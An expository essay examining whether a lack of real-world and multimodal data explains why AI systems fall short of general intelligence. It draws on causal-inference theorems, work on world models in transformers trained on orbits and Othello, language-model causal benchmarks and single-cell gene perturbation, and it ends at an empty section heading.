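# Is real-world and multimodal data what separates narrow AI from AGI?

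## What the claim says and why people hold it

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, cannot read an X-ray. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across the range of cognitive tasks. Some people attribute the gap between the two to data. They argue that today's systems learn mostly from data already in data centres and are poor at combining different kinds of data, such as text, pictures, sound, touch and sensor readings. In their view, until engineers fix both problems, AI will lack the causal understanding, robustness and intentionality it needs to become general.

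The account has well-known researchers behind it. It is also really several claims, and some of the people who hold one version reject another.

### What counts as general

AGI has no agreed definition, and part of the disagreement concerns physical work. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but a system that can't do physical work might still qualify, depending on how one counts "most". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prefers to define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and spent twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, focuses on the physical world instead. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he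 supports his view that machines fall short by arguing that nobody has built a domestic robot or a car that drives itself everywhere, and that no machine can do what a ten-year-old or even a house cat can.

If the test for AGI includes physical tasks such as folding laundry, a system needs some way of learning about laundry, and the claim about data is nearly true by definition. If the test covers only cognitive tasks, the claim needs independent support.

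The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) includes statements from researchers at a workshop on neuroscience and AI. One of them, the computer scientist Christopher Kanan, points out that in the 2000s AGI meant a human-like ability to learn new tasks and carry knowledge between fields, but by the 2020s it meant doing most paid work at or above human level. He expects people to stop using the term.

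Large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, are neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) notes that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose medical complaints and summarise legal documents. No chess program had that range, so "narrow" is the wrong word. Experts disagreed over whether "general" is the right one in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the AGI era had begun. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, saw meaningful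 progress but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the term an "irrelevant marketing term", and his new statement of principles shifts the emphasis from a future AGI towards present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

The claim needs a small change before anyone can test it, because the systems worth asking about are already broad, though their abilities are uneven. The question is why they fail at some tasks, and whether a lack of real-world and multimodal data is the reason.

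### Two gaps and three capacities

The acquisition gap is the difference between learning from stored data and being able to obtain new data from the world. A model with a fixed training set can't order a blood test when it is unsure of a diagnosis, as a doctor can. Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?*, describe the gap for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools. They don't count looking things up in a prepared library as acquisition. They also exclude active learning, in which an algorithm picks which items from a pool a person should label, because somebody had to assemble the pool. They think the hard part is getting usable data in the first place, from incompatible agency reports, ageing factory sensors or laboratory experiments. The paper is about deploying AI reliably and makes no claim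 about AGI.

A multimodal system handles more than one kind of data, but it can still have an integration gap. This means it accepts those kinds of data but does not use them together to reach a conclusion that none gives alone.

*Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks* (DiSanto, 2023) is an early paper that describes both gaps, in real-world experience and in combining different kinds of data. DiSanto reasons that artificial networks already imitate the brain's processing, so the distance between machine and human must come from "sensory perception and information-gathering abilities". People absorb a continuous stream of experience without trying, while a model sees only what an annotator thought relevant. He illustrates the second gap with a juror, who weighs a suspect's testimony, eyewitness accounts and physical evidence to reach one verdict. A network may match a forensic sketch to a face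 tolerably well, but he calls relating the separate pieces of evidence an "insurmountable challenge", even with a good model for each.

DiSanto reports no experiment, and his first step is weak. A network can borrow ideas from the brain without processing information the way a brain does, so he has not shown that data is the only difference left. "Insurmountable" also looks hasty, because a survey of brain-inspired computing by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) describes Google's Gemini as a single model built to take in text, code, audio, images and video. But taking in all of these is not the same as weighing them as a juror does, and the survey still lists embodiment and causal reasoning among the things current AI lacks.

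According to the account under test, closing the gaps should bring three capacities. The first is causal understanding, the ability to predict what would follow from an action or change, as well as what usually occurs together. In statistical notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to take the value x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x. Suppose a village keeps a barometer whose needle is low on half of all days, and storms follow nine in ten of the low days and one in ten of the others. The probability of a storm given a low needle is 0.9. The probability of a storm when somebody pushes the needle down cannot be worked out from the records alone, because two explanations fit them equally well. If low needles caused storms, pushing the needle down would bring a storm nine times in ten. If air pressure moves the needle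 and also brings the storm, pushing the needle has no effect on the weather, and storms come at their ordinary rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The village's records are observational data, which show what happened without the learner changing anything, whereas interventional data show what happened after someone deliberately changed something. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) restates a general result that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If several causal structures fit the observations equally well but imply different effects of an intervention, no function of the observations alone can predict the effect, because it would have to return two different numbers for the same input. Adding causal assumptions can resolve the ambiguity.

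A further qualification, more important for language models, is that stored data is not always observational. It can include the results of other people's interventions, such as clinical trials, physics experiments and failed recipes, and a system can learn from these reports without acting in the world itself. A system on the wrong side of the acquisition gap may therefore have a good deal of interventional data, but it cannot run new trials.

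A system is robust if it still performs well when conditions differ from those in training, a difference that engineers call distribution shift. More varied data helps by making fewer conditions unfamiliar. The more ambitious hope is that a system with the right causal picture would cope with conditions that no data set covered.

Writers on AI often conflate two meanings of "intentionality". Philosophers use the word for aboutness, a state's being about something in the world. In ordinary speech it suggests goal-directedness, acting from a lasting aim. Something can have the first without the second, as a map is about a city but has no goals. In the workshop statements that Fellous and colleagues collected, the neuroscientist Joe Paton is concerned with aboutness when he asks how a language model could learn what "grasp" means without ever having grasped anything. Whether words need a body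 behind them is a separate dispute, which text-only models complicate. The engineer Ali Minai is concerned with goal-directedness when he demands internally generated objectives, drives and self-motivation.

It is plausible that contact with things helps a system's states be about those things, which is what people mean by grounding. It is much less clear why more data of any kind would give a system aims. In systems that learn by trial and error, aims come from the reward that the designers chose.

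### Four grades of access to data

"Real-world data" is too loose a phrase to test anything with. A system's access to data comes in roughly four grades.

1. Recorded data. The system learns from a fixed collection of text, photographs, film or sensor logs, and nothing it does affects what comes next.
2. Simulated interaction. The system acts inside a game, a physics simulator or some other rule-bound program and learns from the outcomes. It can intervene as often as its designers can afford, but whatever it finds out is true, in the first instance, of the simulator.
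3. Live digital access. The system searches the web, runs code, operates a computer, writes to people or reads sensors as they report. Its actions have real effects, by way of software and of the people at the other end.
4. Physical action with feedback. The system moves an arm, a vehicle or a laboratory instrument and senses the result.

The grades overlap. Silver and Sutton imagine a scientific agent that steers a telescope or a laboratory robot through a digital interface, which belongs to both the third grade and the fourth. The numbering also doesn't rank the grades by usefulness, since an AI will learn more mathematics from a proof-checking program than from a robot arm.

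Access to data is also separate from learning from it. A language model with web access can find and use this morning's news without retaining any of it. Fellous and colleagues observe that such models have only two time scales, a long and expensive training phase and then a period of use in which the network's weights stay fixed. Each case therefore raises the questions of what data the system could reach and whether reaching it changed the system afterwards.

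### The four-year-old and the library

LeCun's best-known argument for the claim compares the data used to train a large language model with the data a child takes in by eye. The model learns from about 30 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). At 3 bytes each, that is about 9 × 10¹³ bytes, nearly all the publicly available text on the internet, and a person would need some 400,000 years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes through sight alone, about as much data as the biggest models have been trained on. According to The Next Web, LeCun concludes that children learn about gravity, motion and the behaviour of objects from watching, and that systems which know the world only through text miss most of it.

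*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) records an earlier version of the comparison, which assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each and 10 bytes a second for each of the two million nerve fibres. That put the text at about 10¹³ bytes and the child's data at about 10¹⁵, so the child had seen about fifty times as much as the model. The later version has roughly nine times as much text and a tenth as much data per fibre, which reduces the ratio to a little over one. Its rate of 2 megabytes (16 megabits) a second is still high, since estimates of what the optic nerves carry run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second. At the bottom of that range, the child's total falls to about 7 × 10¹² bytes, less than a tenth of the text. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, because the ratio can be fifty to one or one to twelve depending on the assumptions.

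A byte count also doesn't measure information. An hour of static from an untuned television fills as much storage as an hour of film, but there is nothing in it to learn. A participant in the forum thread *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* objects to estimates of this kind because most visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve, and because looking at one's bedroom wall again teaches next to nothing. The first objection doesn't apply to LeCun's estimate, which counts data at the optic nerve, but the second does. LeCun answers that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A system learns by hiding part of its input and predicting it from the rest, which is possible only when the parts are related. This is a good answer, but it concedes that learning depends on the structure of the data, which the byte total doesn't measure.

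Children born blind are a harder problem for the claim because they receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data and still learn to talk, reason, plan and find their way to school. High-bandwidth vision therefore cannot be necessary for general intelligence. But other versions of the claim could still be true, since blind children hear, touch, move about and ask questions.

If only words are counted, a child receives far less data than a language model. Frank (2023) estimates, as a soft upper bound, that people around a child produce about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from 500 billion tokens, about eight thousand times as many. Frank's possible explanations for how children make up the difference include grounding language in input from several senses, an evolved starting point, and the freedom to choose where to look and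 whom to ask. The word counts don't show which of these is responsible.

LeCun's argument supports training on another kind of stored data, but it gives no reason to think that a system must collect its own, which is what the acquisition gap requires. His four-year-old learns by watching. If watching were enough, recorded video would do, and there is plenty of it. At the commonly quoted rate of 500 hours a minute, people upload 16,000 hours to YouTube in about half an hour.

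### Experience, bodies and theory

That reason comes from David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method in which a system learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They argue that the human data good enough to improve a strong system will soon run out, and that it does not contain new theorems and technologies. They conclude that progress needs data that improves as the system does, which the system can get by interacting with its environment. Without this interaction, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". In their example, a system that had learned to reason from the thoughts of people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got from each stage to the next by making hypotheses and running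 experiments.

They extend the argument to rewards. Today's language models often learn from a person's judgment of an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the judge undervalues. A grounded reward, in their terms, measures the consequences of acting on the answer. For a cake recipe, that would mean a report from someone who baked and ate the cake rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

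Their strongest evidence is AlphaProof, a program that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is impressive support for learning by interaction, but it doesn't support the need for real-world data, because a proof checker only applies formal rules. They admit that earlier systems that mastered games in simulators never made the leap to open-ended problems. They also aim higher than AGI. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, but argue that it probably cannot produce superhuman ability. Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still believe that recorded data will produce a system as capable as an ordinary person. Investors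 have taken to the idea. The blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts the reported first funding round of Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, at about a billion dollars.

Fellous and colleagues go beyond interaction and "hypothesize that embodiment is necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for generally intelligent agents, where embodiment means having a body through which a system senses and acts. Their main reason is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that behaviour grades continuously from the octopus to the chimpanzee to people. But the same reasoning would make cells and a common ancestor necessary, since every agreed example has those too. Their definition also allows an embodied system to be simulated, provided that it senses and acts in a continuing loop with its environment, so the second grade of access could satisfy it.

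Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, also emphasizes bodies, but uses the point to argue against the multimodal half of the claim. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he says that a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook, and that nobody can turn such problems wholly into symbols. He thinks language models give the opposite impression because they have learned facts about the world as rules of grammar. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know the sizes of fridges and apples. A model could reject it by learning which nouns can go on either side of "is in", and with enough text it could learn such a rule for every case. Spiegel offers this as a conjecture. It is hard to test, because a model with enough of these rules would make the same predictions as one that knew about fridges and apples.

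Spiegel argues that adding pictures and sound does not help if engineers train a separate module for each kind of data and then map them all into one shared space of numerical codes. The mapping assumes a neat correspondence that does not exist, since one picture has many true captions and one instruction has many correct movements. The codes also carry only part of the meaning. The rest is in the separate decoders that turn codes back into text or images, and because each decoder has its own training objective, nothing guarantees that they agree. He would instead have one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about, so that the kinds of data are never separated. Spiegel is sure that joining separate modules will fail in the near term, but the essay contains no measurements to justify that certainty. It does show that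 integrating modalities is a different task from adding them.

Marcus Thomas rejects this diagnosis. In his view AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited", and he defines it without reference to human jobs or senses, as a system that can create and improve explanations without bound. He draws on the same result about interventions that supporters of real-world data cite. He would say that an experiment can tell the two barometer stories apart, but somebody first has to think of air pressure and decide which act counts as "setting the needle". Observations do not supply the idea of air pressure. He also argues that training moves a model within a fixed family of functions, so more data just selects among the hypotheses already in that family. Only engineers can enlarge it, for instance by adding a new kind of input.

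This last step is open to doubt. Silver and Sutton note that a language model can, in principle, carry out arbitrary algorithms by writing intermediate steps into its own working text. If so, the family is fixed in the way a programming language is, which does little to limit what one can think up with it. Thomas's narrower point, that an intervention is only as informative as the question behind it, is more convincing.

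### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

These writers agree that current data is inadequate in some way and disagree about what follows. Three readings of the claim need separate tests.

On the first reading, a system cannot become general without real-world and multimodal data. Fellous and colleagues hold that a body is necessary, and DiSanto holds that human-like experience is. A system that had the capacity without the data would be a counterexample. Because there is no agreement that an AGI exists, the claim has to be tested one capacity at a time. If a system with only recorded text could reliably predict the effects of actions that its text does not describe, live contact would not be necessary for that much causal understanding. The grades matter here because a success at the second grade would refute the claim that a physical body is necessary, but not the claim that interaction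 is.

On the second reading, the data is sufficient, so a system with enough of it will develop the three capacities. Few people say so outright. Silver and Sutton come closest, since they believe today's technology is already a strong enough foundation for learning from experience, but even they add "with appropriately chosen algorithms". LeCun does not hold this view, because he wants both video and a different kind of network, one that predicts in an abstract space and ignores unpredictable detail. A system that has large amounts of the data and still fails is evidence against sufficiency, whether it breaks down when conditions change or treats its several kinds of input as if it had only one. A single persistent failure is not quite enough, because a defender can always reply that the system needed more data. That reply becomes less convincing when the data keeps growing and the failure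 does not diminish.

The third reading is that the data merely helps. Seedat and colleagues need only this reading for their purposes. It is the easiest to believe and the hardest to refute, because it could still be true if a system succeeded without the data or failed with it. Testing it requires comparing two systems that differ in the data and in as little else as possible. If the extra data doesn't improve performance on new conditions, that is evidence against the reading. If the same effort spent on a larger model or a better training objective improves performance as much, the reading matters less in practice.

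## A model that predicts orbits without learning gravity

Causal understanding is the only one of the three capacities for which researchers have proved theorems about data. The village barometer's records fit two causal stories, and Elias Bareinboim of Columbia University and three co-authors proved that such cases are typical.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) build on Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three layers. Seeing covers associations, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Doing covers the effects of actions, such as whether an aspirin will cure a headache. Imagining covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. They describe a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable's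 value from other variables and from chance factors outside the system. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every such system, complete knowledge of one layer does not settle all the questions on the layer above. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random, from any smooth distribution over systems, has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, since for any system there is another that produces identical observations but responds differently to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) contains the same result.

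For example, two machines might each print a pair of binary digits, X and Y, on every run. In the copying machine, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X except on a random one in ten runs, when it takes the opposite value. In the hidden-coin machine, a fair coin inside the case sets X, and Y copies that coin with the same error rate, so X has no influence on Y. Both machines print (1, 1) on 45% of runs, (0, 0) on 45%, and each mixed pair on 5%, so nobody could tell them apart even from a billion printed pairs. But if somebody opens the machines and holds X at 1, the copying machine prints Y = 1 with probability 0.9 and the hidden-coin machine does so with probability 0.5, because its Y still depends on the coin.

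Ten interventions can usually tell the two machines apart, which the billion printouts can't. If somebody holds X at 1 for ten runs, the copying machine prints eight or more ones 93% of the time, and the hidden-coin machine does so 5% of the time. A person who reads a reliable log of those ten runs learns as much as the person who held X. The theorem distinguishes observations from interventions, but not a learner who intervenes from one who reads the results.

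Observations can also be misleading. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who don't. But 40% of patients would survive if nobody took the drug, and only 25% if everybody did. Doctors had been giving it to the patients who could benefit, so the records reflect the doctors' judgment as well as the drug's effect.

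Even experiments cannot establish whether a particular patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Suppose half the treated patients and half the untreated patients in a trial recover. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save everyone who would otherwise have died and kill everyone who would otherwise have lived. The trial results would be the same in both cases.

Researchers still often infer causes from observations by adding assumptions. If an engineer guarantees that the machine has no hidden coin and sets X before Y, the printed pairs are enough to work out the effect of holding X. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem allows such inferences in some cases, but shows that they need support from something besides the observations. The observations can lack much of the information needed. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems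 in which a fixed number of bits is enough to answer every observational question, while the number needed for the interventional questions grows with the square of the system's size. That is a worst case, and how often real data resembles it is an open question.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Causal understanding matters partly because a demanding kind of robustness requires it. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

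They measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent's average payoff falls short of the best possible. They treat each shift as an intervention on the environment and tell the agent which shift has occurred. If an agent has zero regret under all such shifts and random mixtures of them, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff, including variables the agent never sees. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret.

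The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent wins a pound for correctly guessing Y on one of the two machines. An operator will hold X at 1 with probability q, and otherwise will hold Y at 0. A guess of 1 is then right with probability q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and is the better guess when that product exceeds one half. For the copying machine, the switch happens at q = 5/9, because 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, but for the hidden-coin machine it never happens. Dividing one half by the value of q at which the agent switches gives the effect of X on Y. An agent with no information about that effect could switch at the right point only by luck.

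The theorem requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment, as when a program labels an image, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other cases. It also requires that the best decision depend on conditions in the environment, and it exempts a negligible set of finely balanced environments. The hardest condition for real systems to meet will be robustness to interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment and who must judge their risks at once, without experimenting on them. An agent that copes with fewer shifts would reveal a less complete causal model.

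Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result about new goals. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, its rules don't change, and the agent can see all of it. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Let δ be its failure rate, so that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, and let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

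√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.37 for goals of 5 steps, 0.11 for 50 steps and 0.03 for 500. Competence at long-range goals therefore requires accurate knowledge of what actions do. The choices of an agent that cares only about the next step need not reveal anything about transition probabilities.

Handling new goals also requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. An agent can plan well by predicting how two features of its surroundings will change together, even without information about which one affects the other. It needs that information when somebody interferes with one of them. A system could therefore be general in the goals it can pursue and still fail when conditions change.

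Neither theorem specifies where the data must come from. Richens and Everitt add only that the training data must be enough to identify the causal model, which is possible with records of interventions or with suitable assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained an agent on trajectories that a random policy had produced in an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions, so the agent did not choose the actions it learned from. They still recovered the world's rules from the agent's choices with a low average error, although it failed completely at some goals. The theorems support one part of the account under test, the link between robustness and causal understanding, but they don't require a camera, a body or a second kind of data.

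### Twenty billion tokens of planets

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether accurate prediction brings this sort of knowledge with it. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs much else. The paper examined whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn about that force.

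They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded a sequence of 1,000 positions from each. Half the sequences had a week between observations and half had six months. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network handled positions the way a language model handles words. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind today's language models, on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

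On solar systems it had not seen, the model accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet would stay where it was. At a hundred steps ahead, the error was about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For the planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. With the same number of labels, a crude method that looked up the two most similar labelled cases did well, though it had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

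They repeated the test on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. Five samples of the data produced five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The look-up method gave Newton's law every time.

The formulas are weaker evidence against the model than the bad predictions, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, including noise. The task was also hard for a reason unrelated to gravity. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star, so an orbit reveals little about the planet's mass. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network two labelled forces from each test orbit, after which only distance affects the answer. They also trained another network on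 pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula fitted to its answers was m₁/eʳ, in which the force does weaken with distance, but at the wrong rate and with one mass missing.

A broader test gave the same result. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets whose answers depended on a solar system's masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and retrained the network on each. The retrained networks tended to give similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in similar states.

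The network's data included no case in which Kepler's geometry gives the wrong answer. Because the planets are so light, the simulator left out their pull on each other, and every planet followed a perfect ellipse. A network that had learned ellipses and their timing could therefore predict perfectly without any notion of force. This network had only one kind of stored data, so it seems to fit the account under test, but a hidden common cause did not keep it from learning gravity, because the simulator chose the masses of the star and planet and the size and shape of each orbit independently and at random, as an experimenter would.

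Newton also worked out the law of gravitation without experimenting on the planets, by applying laws of motion to Kepler's ellipses. Vafa and colleagues note that another team had already recovered the law from orbital data in 2023, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that much weaker assumptions are enough. They first blame the bins. The network isn't told that neighbouring bins are close together and has to learn this from data, which the network released by Vafa and colleagues had only partly done. The best linear map from its codes for the bins back to true coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network can't find a law that depends on distance if it can't measure distance. In a simpler test on sine waves, the benefit of more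 data levelled off, while cutting the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped dramatically.

Liu and colleagues instead give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without sorting them into bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues agree that small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, so they add noise to the positions during training, and the network learns to handle imperfect input. With noise, the ordinary numbers outperformed the bins at every amount of data they tried.

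Their last change is to limit how far back the network can look. Over a short interval Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration towards the star. The next position depends only on the current position, the one before it and the acceleration. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse through the past points and continue it. A network that sees only the last few points has too little of the curve to do that, and it needs something equivalent to the acceleration. Liu and colleagues report that long histories produced networks that worked like Kepler, and short ones produced internal representations of Newton's force.

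If this holds up, a lack of real-world or multimodal data does not explain the failure, because all three changes concern how the network handles positions and none adds another kind of data or an experiment. However, Liu and colleagues used an easier data set, in which a single planet orbits a star whose pull is always the same. People who already knew Newton's mechanics also chose the short history. The extra ingredient was an assumption, as one would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem when observations are not enough.

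### Taxi routes and Othello boards

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and different co-authors had found a similar problem in a network they trained on taxi routes through New York. The network almost always chose a legal next turn, but the street map implied by its routes was incoherent, and it performed badly when the researchers forced it to take detours.

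Evidence from the board game Othello seems to point the other way. As Richens and Everitt recount, Li and colleagues trained a network in 2022 to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could then read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training data. This suggests that a network can learn the state of a small world from records in a single format.

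In their 2025 tests, Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 20 million games of Othello. Its preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then retrained it on small data sets that gave each board position a random label, so sequences of moves leading to the same position always shared a label. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1, the network scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, compared with 0.71 for the same network without any Othello training. For telling different positions apart, Othello training reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained network tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves.

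Training on games did help with simpler questions about the board. The trained network correctly identified which colour held more squares 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. It had evidently learned a good deal about the board, probably as much as it needed to choose legal moves. Richens and colleagues' exemption for agents that look one step ahead is a loose parallel, since all these networks learned by predicting the next item in a sequence.

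Missing data can't explain the Othello result, because a list of moves determines the position completely. The training objective explains it better. A network trained to predict the next move isn't penalised for confusing two positions that allow the same moves, just as the network trained on orbits wasn't penalised for learning ellipses without learning gravity.

### Other people's experiments

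Language models learn from far richer records than an orbit model does, because their text includes reports of other people's interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem assumes that the learner has only observations, so it doesn't rule out a language model answering questions about interventions. Richens and Everitt mention 2023 work in which language models got the best results to date on tests of causal reasoning, and a dispute over whether the models were really reasoning about causes.

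This is a good reply to the claim that stored data must be observational. But reports cover only the interventions that somebody carried out and wrote up, so a biologist who wants to know what an untested combination of genes does may still have to switch those genes off. A model can also have read about a law and still not apply it where it is needed.

Vafa and colleagues' test of three language models illustrates the second limit. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems. Each path had 450 points, and the models were given the size of the force at 10 of them and had to predict the rest. The prompt described the orbit but called the forces only "outcomes". Newton's law had surely appeared many times in the training data, and it is easy to check against the 10 given forces, because multiplying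 each one by the squared distance gives the same number. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test was small, and newer models have replaced all three, so it shows that reading about a law was not always enough in 2025 and leaves open whether it is now.

Results from 2026 are mixed, and some of the tests are doubtful. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,200 questions from the CounterBench benchmark. They scored between 49% and 52%, where guessing gives about 50%. The study used a one-word prompt, and allowing the models a medium amount of reasoning made no clear difference. The much older GPT-3.5 scored 48.6%, while a random forest, a simple statistical method that combines decision trees, scored 79.1%. Since a random forest has no understanding of causes, the wording or format of the questions probably reveals many of the answers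 to a system trained on examples. Scores that don't change over several generations of models also suggest a fault in the test, so these results are poor evidence that the models can't reason about causes.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six models on open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.62, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable mechanisms govern the consequences. What-if questions belong to the layer of imagining, so graders usually have no experiment to check an answer against, and the scores depend partly on what they consider a good answer.

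Progress is easier to see on questions with numerical answers. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on causal problems in data science. GPT-6 had a pass rate of 96.1% against 81.0% for GPT-5.5 in one ranking, and 90.4% against 69.0% in another. In both, GPT-6's median error was a little over a third of GPT-5.5's. Other models were close behind GPT-6 or ahead of it, and in the second ranking GLM 5.3 came first and GPT-6 fourth. Given such a large improvement between two generations of one company's models, it is risky to treat a causal failure in last year's models as a permanent limit of learning from text.

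The acquisition gap also concerns an earlier step, when the system decides what to try. *ACED-Bench* (October 2026) is one of the few tests of this step, and it covers both how language-model agents acquire causal evidence and how they act on it. In the two-machine example, choosing the experiment is easy because X is the obvious thing to hold still. Most real problems offer many things to change and no hint about which ones matter, and games with unstated rules are an easy way to set such problems.

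## Predicting what a cell does when a gene is switched off

A human cell has roughly 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins. A gene is active, or expressed, when the cell copies it into RNA. Switching one gene off usually changes the activity of others. Drug developers want to predict these changes because many drugs work by blocking the product of a single gene. But no laboratory could run every experiment, since there are about 200 million pairs of genes to switch off together, and the effects can differ between a liver cell and a nerve cell. Biologists know which data is missing, but producing it is expensive.

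Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells, giving each cell a profile of thousands of numbers. The method destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after a change. They have gathered the profiles of many millions of cells, mostly unaltered, into atlases. They use these atlases to train foundation models, which are large networks that learn from broad data and can then be adapted to particular tasks. In training, researchers often hide the counts for some genes in a profile and have the network predict them from the rest.

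To find out what a gene does, biologists run perturbation experiments, usually with a method called Perturb-seq. It uses CRISPR to turn a different gene down or up in each cell of a large batch, then sequences the cells individually. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two of these screens, with 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations and more than 170,000 cells in each. Cells receive the changes largely at random, so the results are interventional, like those of a randomised trial.

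To predict the effect of switching off a gene with a foundation model, researchers set the gene's value to zero in a cell's recorded expression profile and see what the network predicts for the other genes, as the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* explains. But the network has mostly learned which genes rise and fall together in undisturbed cells, and under the causal hierarchy theorem there is no guarantee that these patterns hold when a gene is switched off.

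### Deep networks against addition

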